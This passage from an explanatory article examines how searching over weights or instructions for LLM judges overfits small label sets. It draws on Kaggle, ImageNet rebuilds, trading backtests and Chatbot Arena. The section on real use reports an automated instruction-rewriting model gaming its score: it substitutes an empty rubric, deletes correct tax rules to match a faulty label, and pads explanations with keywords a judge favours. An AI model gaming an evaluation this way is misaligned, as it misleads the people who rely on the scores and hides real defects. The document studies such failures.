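On RewardBench and Arena100K, equal weights did about as well as fitted ones. On LLMBar, equal weights did barely better than always predicting 50%, and worse than the best single judge. A plain average counts a weak judge as much as a strong one, and the LLMBar panel seems to have depended heavily on one strong judge. Adding DeepSeek V4 Flash to the other six judges cut the lookup tables' error on LLMBar from 0.226 to 0.204. The fitted weights also had plenty of data, since 300 labels for seven judges is about 43 per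 judge, at least twice Dawes's rule of thumb.

An ordinary benchmark score is an equal-weights rule too, because every question counts the same. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested whether unequal weights on the questions would rank language models more as users would. The items here are the language models, and the signals are their results on 21,065 questions from five benchmarks. If $s_i$ is the weighted score of model $i$, the search minimises the sum of

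$$\log\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right)$$

over all pairs in which model $i$ should rank above model $j$. Each term is close to zero when $i$ is well ahead and grows when $j$ is ahead.

Reward models, rather than people, scored each language model's answers to 541 prompts from a sixth benchmark, and those scores set the target ranking. With one reward model for helpfulness, equal weights put 54% of pairs of language models with at least 70 billion parameters in the right order, and fitted weights put 78% in the right order. For honesty, the figures were 56% and 77%. With a different reward model for helpfulness, equal weights got 48% and fitted weights got 62%. A single task, picked from the 52 available for its agreement with the target, also got 62%.

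Equal weights probably did so badly here because, in contrast to Dawes's signals, nobody had picked these 21,065 questions to measure helpfulness or honesty.

Better weights cannot make up for information missing from the judges' scores. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared judges with human raters on answers in Indian languages. They used ridge regression to predict the average human rating from all the judges' scores, and tested the fit by cross-validation. Five judges together explained 45% of the variance in ratings of task quality, which has checkable criteria, but only about 20% for linguistic acceptability and for hallucinations. On 405 answers to health questions, a fitted combination of 14 judges did no better than giving every answer the average rating.

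Adding judges to a plain average soon stopped helping much. For linguistic acceptability, Mukherjee and colleagues report angles that correspond to a correlation with human raters of about 0.25 for one judge and 0.38 for an average of five. Their extrapolation to an unlimited number of similar judges corresponds to about 0.40, still below the 0.43 of a single human rater, because the judges share some errors that averaging can't remove.

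### How few labels are too few

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a developer who has only 16 or 64 labels in total. In one version, the developer searched over methods and panels of judges. In the other, the developer used a method fixed in advance for that type of task and fitted only its weights. Searching led to higher error in seven of eight comparisons, although one of the seven was nearly a tie. With 64 labels on RewardBench, for example, the error was 0.032 with the search and 0.025 with the fixed method.

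With 16 labels on LLMBar and Arena100K, both methods had errors above 0.25, which is the error from ignoring all seven judges and predicting 50% every time.

The reweighting results of Cao and colleagues suggest a similar minimum. Reweighting made two of the four judges worse with 32 labels per source and one worse with 64, but it improved all four with 128. In a separate test of nine judges on three datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels. It is surprising that fitting to 32 labels did so little harm, because that is far too few to determine 87 weights.

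Even a much simpler adjustment can need more labels than a developer is likely to have. Mukherjee and colleagues used a few human ratings to try to correct the scores of two judges they had already trained on health answers. They fitted a slope and an intercept for each of four rubrics (clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness), then pooled the rubrics and measured the correlation with human ratings on the remaining answers. The table shows averages over 500 random draws.

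| Rated answers used for the correction | sarvam-m | gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

With up to 80 rated answers, the correction made both judges worse. With 160, it slightly improved one of them.

A slope in this experiment acts like a weight, because it sets how much a rubric's scores vary within the pooled total. The slopes were hard to estimate because the judges' scores correlated so weakly with people's ratings. If the true correlation on a rubric is 0.13, a sample of 20 answers has about a 28% chance of showing a negative correlation, and the correction then reverses the order of that rubric's scores. With 80 answers the chance is still about 12%. Estimating the slopes would take fewer labels if the judge agreed better with people.

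Reweighting benchmark questions took far more data, which Gutierrez and colleagues put at around 1,000 language models and 5,000 questions. A thousand models make about 500,000 pairs, but the labels for those pairs are not independent, because each model appears in 999 of them. Because there are more questions than models, the data may also leave many of the weights undetermined.

They also found that as few as 20 of the 1,000 models could be enough, which shows that most of the models added little. But an oracle selected those 20 using information that a developer would not have, so the result doesn't give developers a way to choose them.

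### What a wider search costs

Zhu and colleagues report the test error for three searches of increasing width. The narrowest uses all seven judges and varies only the type of weighted sum. A wider one also varies the number of judges, and the widest allows lookup tables as well.

| Dataset | Type of weighted sum only | Also the number of judges | Also lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.0218 | 0.0225 | 0.0234 |
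| LLMBar | 0.1857 | 0.1857 | 0.1886 |
| SummEval | 0.0433 | 0.0435 | 0.0436 |
| Arena100K | 0.2316 | 0.2324 | 0.2318 |

The wider searches include everything in the narrowest one, so with perfect information they could never do worse. But on real labels, neither beat the narrowest search on any dataset. In another test, the researchers let the search for lookup tables consider up to 32 more ways of assembling the panel, and the test error rose on all four datasets, by between 0.0007 and 0.0019. The differences are about the size of the standard errors, so the evidence shows that widening the search didn't help, but not that it did much harm.

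The weighted sum that the search chose had a test error between 0.001 and 0.011 above that of the best weighted sum available. These figures overstate the loss, because the researchers identified the "best" one by its score on the test labels, which favours candidates that scored well by luck. The small loss matches the calculations about large sets of similar candidates, where the winner's score can be too high without the choice being a bad one. The results measure how much error a poor choice adds but not the selection gap, because the researchers report test errors and not the winner's error on the labels used to choose it.

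### Weights that suit one dataset

When Cao and colleagues used all their training labels, the average agreement of the 21 judges rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and every judge improved. The gain was measured on test pairs, so it is not just a chance fit to the training pairs. But both sets came from the same 17 sources, so the gain doesn't show whether the improvement would carry over to another source, and some of their other results suggest caution.

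One dataset, RM-Bench, accounts for a large part of the gain. The average gain on the other 16 is 3.99 points. If every dataset counts equally, the gain on RM-Bench must have been about 29 points. Cao and colleagues explain that the paired answers in their RM-Bench sample differ clearly in style, which makes the labels easy to predict from the attributes. The fitted weights presumably reflect how the dataset was constructed. They would also do well on held-out pairs from RM-Bench, because those pairs were constructed the same way.

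Some attributes even correlate with preference in opposite directions in different datasets. Longer answers tend to be preferred in Nectar and rejected in another dataset, PPE Best-of-K, so a length weight fitted to either one would tend to push scores in the wrong direction in the other. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting separate weights for each source, which a developer can do only with labels from the cases that matter.

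The judges also disagreed most about some of the attributes that should matter most. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. But they agreed on only 64.2% of comparisons for factual accuracy and 66.0% for the final answer's correctness, against 91.5% for harmfulness. Two judges answering at random would agree half the time. In the earlier example, a search relied on polish as a stand-in for quality because the direct measure of quality was noisy. The low agreement on accuracy suggests that a search over these attributes could rely on style for the same reason.

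Gutierrez and colleagues came closer to measuring transfer. They fitted the question weights on small and medium-sized language models and tested them on larger ones, so the 78% accuracy for models with at least 70 billion parameters already includes any loss from the change in size. Subtracting that figure from the accuracy on new models of the training sizes would give the transfer gap for model size. But the prompts and reward models were the same in training and testing, so the experiment did not test a change in what users ask for or prefer.

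### Searching over instructions

Most developers who tune a judge rewrite its instructions rather than adjust numerical weights. Even small changes in wording can change many of its verdicts. Zhu and colleagues asked four of their judges for only a letter instead of a verdict in JSON, a structured text format. On LLMBar, this changed 32.9% of the individual verdicts but raised the panel's overall error by less than 0.01.

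Such large differences make a search over instructions riskier than a search over neighbouring weights. Suppose that two versions are each 70% accurate and that every changed verdict switches between right and wrong. By the formula for candidates that share their luck, the correlation between their benchmark scores is then

$$\rho=1-\frac{0.329}{2\times0.70\times0.30}\approx0.22.$$

If a developer tries five such versions on 30 examples, the best score will be about 9 points too high on average. With five weight settings whose scores have a correlation of 0.9, the best score would be about 3 points too high.

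Instructions also give less control over a judge's priorities than weights do. For each judge and source, Cao and colleagues took the six attributes with the largest fitted weights and compared a rubric listing them in the judge's instructions with a weighted sum of the same six. The weighted sum agreed better with the reference labels for three of four judges and was 0.07 points lower for the fourth. For the smallest judge, the rubric raised agreement, but the priorities implied by the judge's verdicts moved further from those that best fitted the labels. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that a judge's priorities match people's, and an edit to a rubric can preserve agreement with the benchmark while lowering it elsewhere.

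An automated search over instructions shows how hard it is to confirm a gain. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) built a panel that decides whether evidence supports a claim. Its three members are copies of GPT-5.5 Chat with different instructions: a skeptic to look for errors, an advocate to look for support, and an expert to check details. They debate for two rounds, and a fixed rule combines their votes. The search used a language model to read the panel's mistakes and propose new instructions for one member at a time, then kept the versions that helped on at least part of a development set.

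On 120 held-out items, one rewrite of the skeptic's instructions raised accuracy by 5.83 points, and by 5.00 points in a replication. Ji reports that the first result is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven alternatives tested.

With only 120 items, the rewrite's gain of 5.83 points could hardly have been statistically significant after correction for the seven alternatives. The gain is a net seven items. In the best case, the rewrite fixed seven items and broke none, and the two-sided probability of that happening by chance is $2\times(1/2)^7\approx0.016$. The simplest correction multiplies this by seven, which gives 0.11, above the usual limit of 0.05. To pass, the rewrite would have needed to fix at least nine items and break none, a gain of 7.5 points.

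The held-out items played no part in writing the new instructions, so the 5.83-point gain can't come from a chance fit to the development set. But picking the best of seven alternatives by their held-out scores creates a new selection gap. If one version is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the items for any two versions, the best of seven useless rewrites would appear to gain about 4 points on average. The replication makes it less likely that this rewrite was useless. Further searching seems unlikely to help much, since every version got the same 49 of the 120 items wrong, and no choice among those versions could have raised accuracy above 59%.

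A small development set makes the search unreliable. Suppose one version of the instructions is truly 8 points more accurate than another, because it alone is right on 14% of cases and the other alone is right on 6%. On 24 examples, the two versions will tie about 13% of the time and the worse one will score higher another 13% of the time, so a developer would fail to identify the better version about a quarter of the time. With 120 examples, this would happen only about 3% of the time.

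Instructions can also include examples that people have rated. Mukherjee and colleagues gave three untrained judges up to three rated examples for each language and rubric. On the health answers, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.106 to 0.184 for sarvam-m, from 0.124 to 0.166 for gemma-3, and from 0.011 to 0.019 for aya-expanse. The first two correlations are higher than those the trained versions reached after a correction fitted on 160 rated answers. The examples differed from the test questions but came from the same source, so the experiment does not test transfer. Agreement with people also remained very weak.

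### One panel on six benchmarks

Before running the search, Ji tested the original panel on six benchmarks where the task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim or an answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single GPT-5 mini judge, both overall and split by whether the evidence did support the claim.

| Benchmark | All claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
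|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (Wikipedia facts with subtle edits) | +8.5 | +18.0 | −1.1 |
| Composed (four claims joined together) | +2.0 | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved documents) | +2.0 | −6.7 | +10.7 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | +0.5 | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| WiCE (detailed Wikipedia claims) | −2.0 | −8.0 | +4.1 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | −4.4 | −7.1 | −1.7 |

The gains on VitaminC and Composed and the loss on SciFact are larger than sampling error would explain, but the other three results are not. The panel and the single judge also use different models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of debate. When Ji replaced the single judge with a reasoning model, the panel went from leading by 8.5 points on VitaminC to trailing by 1.3.

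Nobody had tuned the panel on any of these benchmarks, so a selection gap did not cause the differences between them. The differences illustrate the risk of choosing a judge on one benchmark and using it elsewhere. A developer who tested both systems only on VitaminC would choose the panel and expect to gain 8.5 points, but would lose 4.4 points if the real cases resembled SciFact.

The proportions of a benchmark can mislead in the same way even when its items are realistic. All six test sets contain equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. On RAGTruth, the panel accepts fewer claims of both kinds than the single judge does, which helps overall when half of the claims are unsupported. If a share $p$ of real claims are supported, the change in accuracy is

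$$-6.7\,p+10.7\,(1-p).$$

This is zero when $p$ is about 0.61. If 80% of the claims in actual use are supported, the 2.0-point gain becomes a loss of about 3.2 points.

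## Records from real use

Developers seldom publish what happened after they tuned a judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures from several months of automatic tuning on commercial systems, most of which review contracts or check compliance. The best evidence on fitting comes from a judge that rates directories of code from 1 to 5. A second language model rewrites the judge's instructions, reruns the judge and keeps the version that agrees best with the reference scores.

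### A judge tuned on 15 directories

The judge gave exactly the reference score on 12 of the 15 directories in the subset used for tuning (80%). With the same instructions, it matched only 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9%). The 54 appear to include the original 15, which would leave 16 matches among the other 39, or 41%. Wahi elsewhere says the subset had 10 cases, which would make it 20 of 44, or 45%.

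A random walk through the company's code picked the directories, so the 15 directories and the 39 should come from the same source. If their labels did too, the fall from 80% to 41% would be a selection gap of 39 points. But senior engineers scored only the 15, and a language model scored the rest, after Wahi had tuned it until its scores came within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. If all scores are whole numbers, the model's scores may differ from the engineers' on up to 30% of directories. A judge that still agreed with the engineers 80% of the time would then match only about 56% to 62% of the model's labels, if the judge's mistakes and the model's are independent.

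The change of labels could therefore account for about half of the fall. It could account for more, because the 0.3 comes from the same 15 directories used to tune the labelling model, and the model's error on the other 39 may be larger. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for 12 matches out of 15 runs from 52% to 96%, even before allowing for the tuning. If engineers scored another 20 or 30 directories, the company could find out how much of the fall was real.

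### An empty rubric that won

In an early prototype, the tuning model replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the scoring program silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The constant 3 was off by 0.92 points on average, compared with 0.96 for the original judge's scores, so the search promoted the empty rubric. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught it, although a table in the same paper lists the incident among the automatic rejections.

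A constant can win this way because average error doesn't measure how well a judge tells good items from bad. Suppose engineers give four directories 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judge ranks them perfectly but has an average error of 1, while a constant 3 has an average error of 0.5. The constant would probably have won on new directories too, so a held-out set would not have revealed the problem. A correlation term, like the one in Romitelli's calibrator, would have given the constant no credit.

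Two other failures began with the labels and the scoring, and more examples of the same kind would have cured neither. In one, a program that converted reviewers' comments into labels marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The tuned system had correctly flagged the omission, so the search deleted its tax rules to make it agree with the label. In the other, the search found that a judge of written explanations favoured certain keywords, and it wrapped every explanation in standard phrases full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system became no better at finding defects. (Those two rates don't fit the size of any suite that Wahi lists, so they may come from different sets of cases.)

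### Six rounds of rewriting

Wahi also reports six rounds of work on the code judge, scored against all 54 directories. The table shows the whole number of directories that each percentage corresponds to.

| Change to the instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
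| Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| Score caps for a similar leak in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| Reasons before the score, same rubric | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewording the rubric did not help but changing the order of the output did. The first conclusion seems fair, at least for these four rewrites. The second rests on three more matches than the original rubric produced. Even if the last version fixed three directories and broke none, the two-sided probability of that by chance is $2\times(1/2)^3=0.25$. Compared with the fifth version, the gain is five directories, and the same calculation gives 0.06.

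The best of six results would look good even if all six versions were equally accurate. If every pair of versions differed on eight of the 54 directories, with one right and the other wrong each time, the best of six would score about 4.7 points above the average. The last version scored 5.9 points above the average. Earlier studies also recommend asking for reasons first, so the change may well help, but the results on these 54 directories can't confirm that it does.

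A report like this can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. Wahi ran each test once, on models from a single family, and can't release the systems for others to check. The paper warns against inferring frequencies from its list, and it calls a tuning run in which nothing went wrong the ordinary case.

### Competitions with a hidden second score

Much larger records are more reassuring. Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, divides each test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public score after every submission and can adjust their models to raise it. The private part decides the final ranking, and nobody sees those scores until the contest ends. If the division is random, the public score minus the private score estimates the selection gap without any transfer gap.

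Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They focused on the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In all but one of these, the private score rose almost exactly in step with the public score. Among the top tenth of submissions, which should be the most overfitted, the two scores differed by about one percentage point in two of the four most popular accuracy contests. The private score was higher in one and lower in the other.

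Five of the 34 contests had clearly larger gaps. One did not split its test set randomly. Another drew all its test data from the brain recordings of seven people. In the other three, the public or private part had between 90 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items.

The contests did show some overfitting. In most of the popular ones, large differences between the public and private scores were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of test items, a difference can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter.

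Kaggle's rules may also have kept the gaps small. Competitors have a reason not to trust the public score because they know the private score decides who wins, but a developer who tunes a judge and reports its score on the same labels has no such reason. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls the earlier evidence reassuring, but notes that researchers usually tune and report on the same labels because the official test labels are often secret.

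In a contest to detect Higgs bosons in physics data, which drew nearly 2,000 participants, one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public ranking but finished eighth, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). Its public results had a sharp peak at one setting that was absent from its private results, which is an example of the selection gap. The team still had a very good model, given that it finished eighth in such a large field.

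Later checks are consistent with this. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the site's first 15 years, finds that public and private scores generally move together over the course of a contest, with considerable variance. *MS MARCO* (2021) took entries from a public ranking of search engines, which used 5,793 queries, and tested them on 45 private ones. On the private queries, scored with the same kind of relevance labels as the public ones, the public leader came third or fourth on average, depending on the measure. Forty-five queries give a noisy ranking, so a drop of two or three places is weak evidence of overfitting.

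### Test sets rebuilt from scratch

Scores fell much further when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two test sets that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they collected new photographs from the original sources and followed the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images.

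A decade of tuning on the same images is one possible cause of the fall. Recht and colleagues split the fall into ordinary sampling error, an "adaptivity gap" and a "distribution gap". The last two correspond to the selection gap and the transfer gap. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error is about one point, which is too small to explain the fall.

They separated the other two by comparing old classifiers with new ones. If reuse had inflated the scores, recent classifiers should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

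Harder photographs would produce this pattern. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration, each classifier has a level of skill and each image a level of difficulty, both on a normal scale. If the new images are harder by a constant amount and equally varied, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}})=\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}})-h,$$

where $a$ is a classifier's accuracy, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $h$ is the same for every classifier. Setting $h$ to 0.45 for CIFAR-10 and 0.33 for ImageNet gives the predictions in the table.

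| Classifier | Old accuracy (%) | Predicted new accuracy (%) | Actual new accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best | 98.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet, best | 82.9 | 73.2 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet, Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 23.8 | 24.1 |

The values of $h$ come from the same results, so the table is not an independent test. It does show that one number per test set is enough to describe losses ranging from 3 to more than 12 points.

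Recht and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing the difficulty on purpose. They asked at least ten paid workers whether each candidate photograph showed the object in question, and used the answers to build three versions of the new ImageNet set. In the main version, workers had picked out the average photograph 73% of the time, close to the 71% for the original set. The figure was 85% in the second version and 93% in the third. The researchers removed wrongly labelled images from all three. Compared with the original images, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the main version and 3.2 points on the second, and rose by 2.1 points on the third. A detail of how people chose the photographs therefore moved accuracy by 14 points, about as much as AlexNet's successors differed from one another.

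Reuse might still have lowered every classifier's score by roughly the same amount, leaving their order unchanged. Recht and colleagues could not rule this out, because doing so would take new images from exactly the original distribution. The random divisions on Kaggle come close to such a test, and the gaps there were small. Given both studies, most of the fall on the rebuilt sets was most likely a transfer gap, which arose even though the researchers were trying to reproduce the original mix.

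### Why reuse did less harm than expected

Test set size explains much of the contrast with the code judge. If ten unrelated judges are each right half the time, the best of them will score about 20 points too high on 15 items, but less than one point too high on 10,000. A developer with 15 directories and a Kaggle competitor with 10,000 test items can therefore search the same way and get very different selection gaps.

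Roelofs and colleagues give two sizes for the public test set of the accuracy-scored Kaggle contest with the most submissions (35,247). Their main text lists 249,344 items and their appendix lists 696. If all the submissions were independent and 70% accurate, the best public score would overstate true accuracy by 0.4 points with the larger set and about 7 points with the smaller one. The contest's public and private scores agreed closely. If 696 is correct, something other than the test set's size kept the top public scores from being inflated.

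The most likely explanation is that the submissions are similar. Competitors tend to use the same software and training data, so chance often raises or lowers their models' scores together, as it does for neighbouring settings of the weights. Recht and colleagues noticed that the CIFAR-10 classifiers shared many errors. They also mention another possible protection: researchers mostly build on clear improvements and so ignore small, lucky ones. Their data gave little reason to prefer either explanation.

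Neither protection is certain to help someone who tunes a judge. Rewriting instructions can change a third of a judge's verdicts, as in the experiments on output format, so the chance errors in two versions' scores may be much less alike than those of two image classifiers. Developers also tend to look at several scores at once, such as accuracy, tone and safety. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that this can weaken the second protection. When a benchmark reports many criteria and developers may weight them as they like, the number of test items needed for reliable scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions would need ten times as many items.

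That result covers the worst case, and the paper's experiments are deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks, so neither shows how often the problem occurs in ordinary development. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) starts from the observation that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests.

### Trading algorithms

Searching seems to have done more damage in financial markets. Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote trading algorithms and tested them on past prices (backtesting). *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), written entirely by Quantopian employees, compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with at least six months of later results. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variance in later performance, a correlation below 0.16. The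 more backtests a user had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the backtest.

The winner of Quantopian's first contest described on the company's forum how he had built his algorithm. He searched the web for lists of the best-performing stocks during the backtest period, then tuned a single setting to limit losses in that period. The algorithm did very well in the one-month contest but very badly afterwards, as the market declined. Counting tuned settings would have missed nearly all of his search, because by picking past winners he had in effect searched the whole stock market.

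The low correlation partly reflects how poorly six months of returns measure an algorithm's quality. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the true ratios varied between algorithms with a standard deviation of 1, knowing them exactly would explain only a third of the variance in six-month results. Wiecki and colleagues explained 17% of that variance with a model that combined many features of the backtest, so the backtests contained useful information beyond their Sharpe ratios.

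A selection gap would explain the link between more backtesting and larger shortfalls, but nobody randomly assigned users to run many or few backtests. Users who tested a lot may have favoured complicated strategies that were more sensitive to market changes, in which case part of their shortfall would be a transfer gap. Professional strategies show a similar shortfall. Alpha Architect (2018), an investment research site, summarises a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks had developed and promoted. The median strategy's performance fell by 73% once it went live. That drop, too, reflects both lucky backtests and changes in the market.

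### Private tests on a public leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines records of two million such votes on 243 models. It reports that the site let a few companies test many versions of their models privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. It identifies 27 private versions that Meta tested in one month before the release of Llama 4.

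Choosing the best of 27 versions is a search over candidates, so the arithmetic is the same as for weights. On the usual Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, a score based on 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 equally good versions would then score about 22 points too high on average. Fresh votes after the release would remove that excess, but not the advantage of choosing from 27 versions, since some may have been better than others.

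Singh and colleagues also argue that the companies with the most votes can fit their models to the site's visitors. In a controlled experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Chance fit would not produce such a gain on separate test questions, so the model got better at what Arena visitors ask for. Whether it also got better or worse at anything else depends on how closely other users resemble those visitors. The gain is therefore a reason to suspect a transfer gap, but it doesn't measure one.

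Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They began the study after one of Cohere's models appeared to receive fewer votes than its rivals. In December 2024 the site's organisers published a policy committing them to show models at consistent rates, but Singh and colleagues say the differences continued. Their interest in the result is a reason to check their counts, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of picking the best of 27.

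## Safeguards against fitting chance

A developer can get the same protection as Kaggle's private scores by setting some labelled examples aside, searching for weights on the rest, and scoring the winning weights once on the held-out set. Chance fit cannot inflate that score, but held-out sets are usually small, so the score can still be far from the rule's true performance.

### What a held-out set can detect

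Romitelli's video calibrator holds out 20% of its examples, so with 100 clips it searches for weights on 80 and tests them on 20. Each held-out clip changes the measured accuracy by 5 percentage points. If the final weights get 16 of the 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from 56% to 94%. The calibrator also reports the held-out correlation between its score and the logged quality rating. A correlation of 0.50 on 20 clips has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.77.

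These intervals are too wide to reveal a typical selection gap. If the benchmark scores of the 3,125 grid settings have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier example, searching on 80 clips should inflate the winner's score by about 6 points. At a true accuracy of 70%, the held-out score has a standard error of about 10 points, so a 6-point gap would usually go undetected.

Comparing two judges on the same items is more precise, because the items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose exactly one of the two judges is right on 15% of items, and the better judge leads by 5 points, so it alone is right on 10% and the other alone on 5%. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, a developer needs about

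$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.15-0.05^2)}{0.05^2}\approx460$$

items. With only 20 items, the better judge would score higher 61% of the time, the two would tie 21% of the time, and the worse judge would score higher 18% of the time.

Wahi reports a held-out test of about this size for a system that reviews contracts. The tuning program split 100 cases into 81 for tuning and 19 for testing and kept that split for the whole run. The language models that proposed changes to the system's instructions never saw the test cases, and the program recorded only the overall pass rate on them. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the tuning cases and 10.5 points on the test cases. Wahi considers this the only result in the paper that supports a claim of generalisation.

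The two figures are similar, but they come from small counts of nine more passes out of 81 and two more out of 19. Even if the new instructions broke no test case, the two-sided probability of two improvements by chance is $2\times(1/2)^2=0.5$. Rerunning an unchanged suite also typically moved the result by up to one case. The test result is consistent with a real gain, but also with a much smaller one.

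Wahi admits that the smaller splits show little. Most had four to eight test cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases had no test set. The program issues a warning when the tuning score rises and the test score does not. Suppose a change fixes one case in nine and breaks none. With four test cases, the chance that it fixes none of them is $(8/9)^4\approx0.62$, and with eight it is 0.39. So the warning would often appear for a good change.

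How labels are divided may matter less than how many there are. Zhu and colleagues tried four ways of dividing totals of 500 to 1,400 labels among three tasks: assembling panels of judges, fitting the weights, and choosing among the results. On each dataset, the test errors of the four splits differed by at most 0.002.

### Nested cross-validation

As Cawley and Talbot's experiments showed, cross-validation understates the error if the developer has already used all the data to choose the settings. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the whole choice inside each round. With 100 examples and a search that also has to choose the strength of a penalty on its weights, it works as follows:

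1. Divide the examples into five outer parts of 20, keeping related examples together, such as clips from the same job.
2. Put one outer part aside and divide the other 80 examples into four inner parts.
3. For each penalty strength, fit the weights on three inner parts and score them on the fourth. Do this four times, leaving out a different inner part each time, and keep the penalty strength with the best average.
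4. Using that penalty strength, fit the weights on all 80 examples and score them once on the outer part.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other four outer parts and average the five outer scores.
6. Run the inner procedure on all 100 examples to get the weights for actual use.

A plain grid search with no settings of its own can skip the inner parts and score every candidate on the 80 examples.

The average in step 5 estimates how well the procedure performs, not how well the particular weights from step 6 perform. It uses all 100 examples, so at 80% accuracy its standard error is roughly 4 points, versus 9 for a single held-out set of 20. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger because the five searches share most of their examples. If the searches choose very different weights, the data hardly determine the weights.

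The method fails when any part of the choice happens outside the loop. For example, a developer who reads all 100 examples before deciding which signals to include has already used the outer parts to make that choice. Splitting related examples across parts causes the same problem. Zhu and colleagues showed each pair of answers to the judges in both orders, and kept both copies in the same block so that a judge panel could not be fitted on one and tested on the other.

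Nested cross-validation is hard to use when a person rewrites a judge's instructions, because that person can't forget the examples from the previous round. An automated rewriter can start afresh each time, but this may take a lot of computation. In Wahi's 100-case run, evaluation used roughly 45 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while writing and reviewing the change used about 15,000. Five outer rounds would use about five times as many tokens for evaluation.

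### Looking at the held-out set more than once

A held-out set gradually becomes part of the benchmark if the developer checks it after every revision. If ten unrelated versions are each 70% accurate, the best will score about 85% on 20 held-out items by chance. Two procedures published in 2015 reduce this problem by limiting what the developer learns from each check.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The developer can study the training examples freely but can reach the held-out set only through this procedure:

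1. Calculate the new rule's average score on the training examples and on the held-out set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, report only that they agree.
3. Otherwise, report the held-out average with noise added.

(The paper's introduction says step 3 returns a noisy training average, but the developer already has that, and the algorithm needs the held-out average.) Differential privacy, a method for making answers depend very little on any single record, supplies the noise. The noise prevents the developer from working out which held-out examples a rule gets right.

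Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the procedure can answer accurately grows exponentially with the number of held-out items $n$, as long as the number of overfitted rules grows no faster than $n^2$. This growth rate does not guarantee useful accuracy with 20 or 100 items. Their second procedure, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a rule's held-out accuracy reaches 80%. If nearly all the answers are the same, they reveal little about the held-out set.

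Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simpler procedure for public leaderboards. It displays a single number, the lowest error so far, and changes it only for clear improvements:

1. Choose a step size $\eta$, such as 5 percentage points.
2. Calculate the new version's error on the held-out set.
3. If this error is more than $\eta$ below the displayed error, display the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
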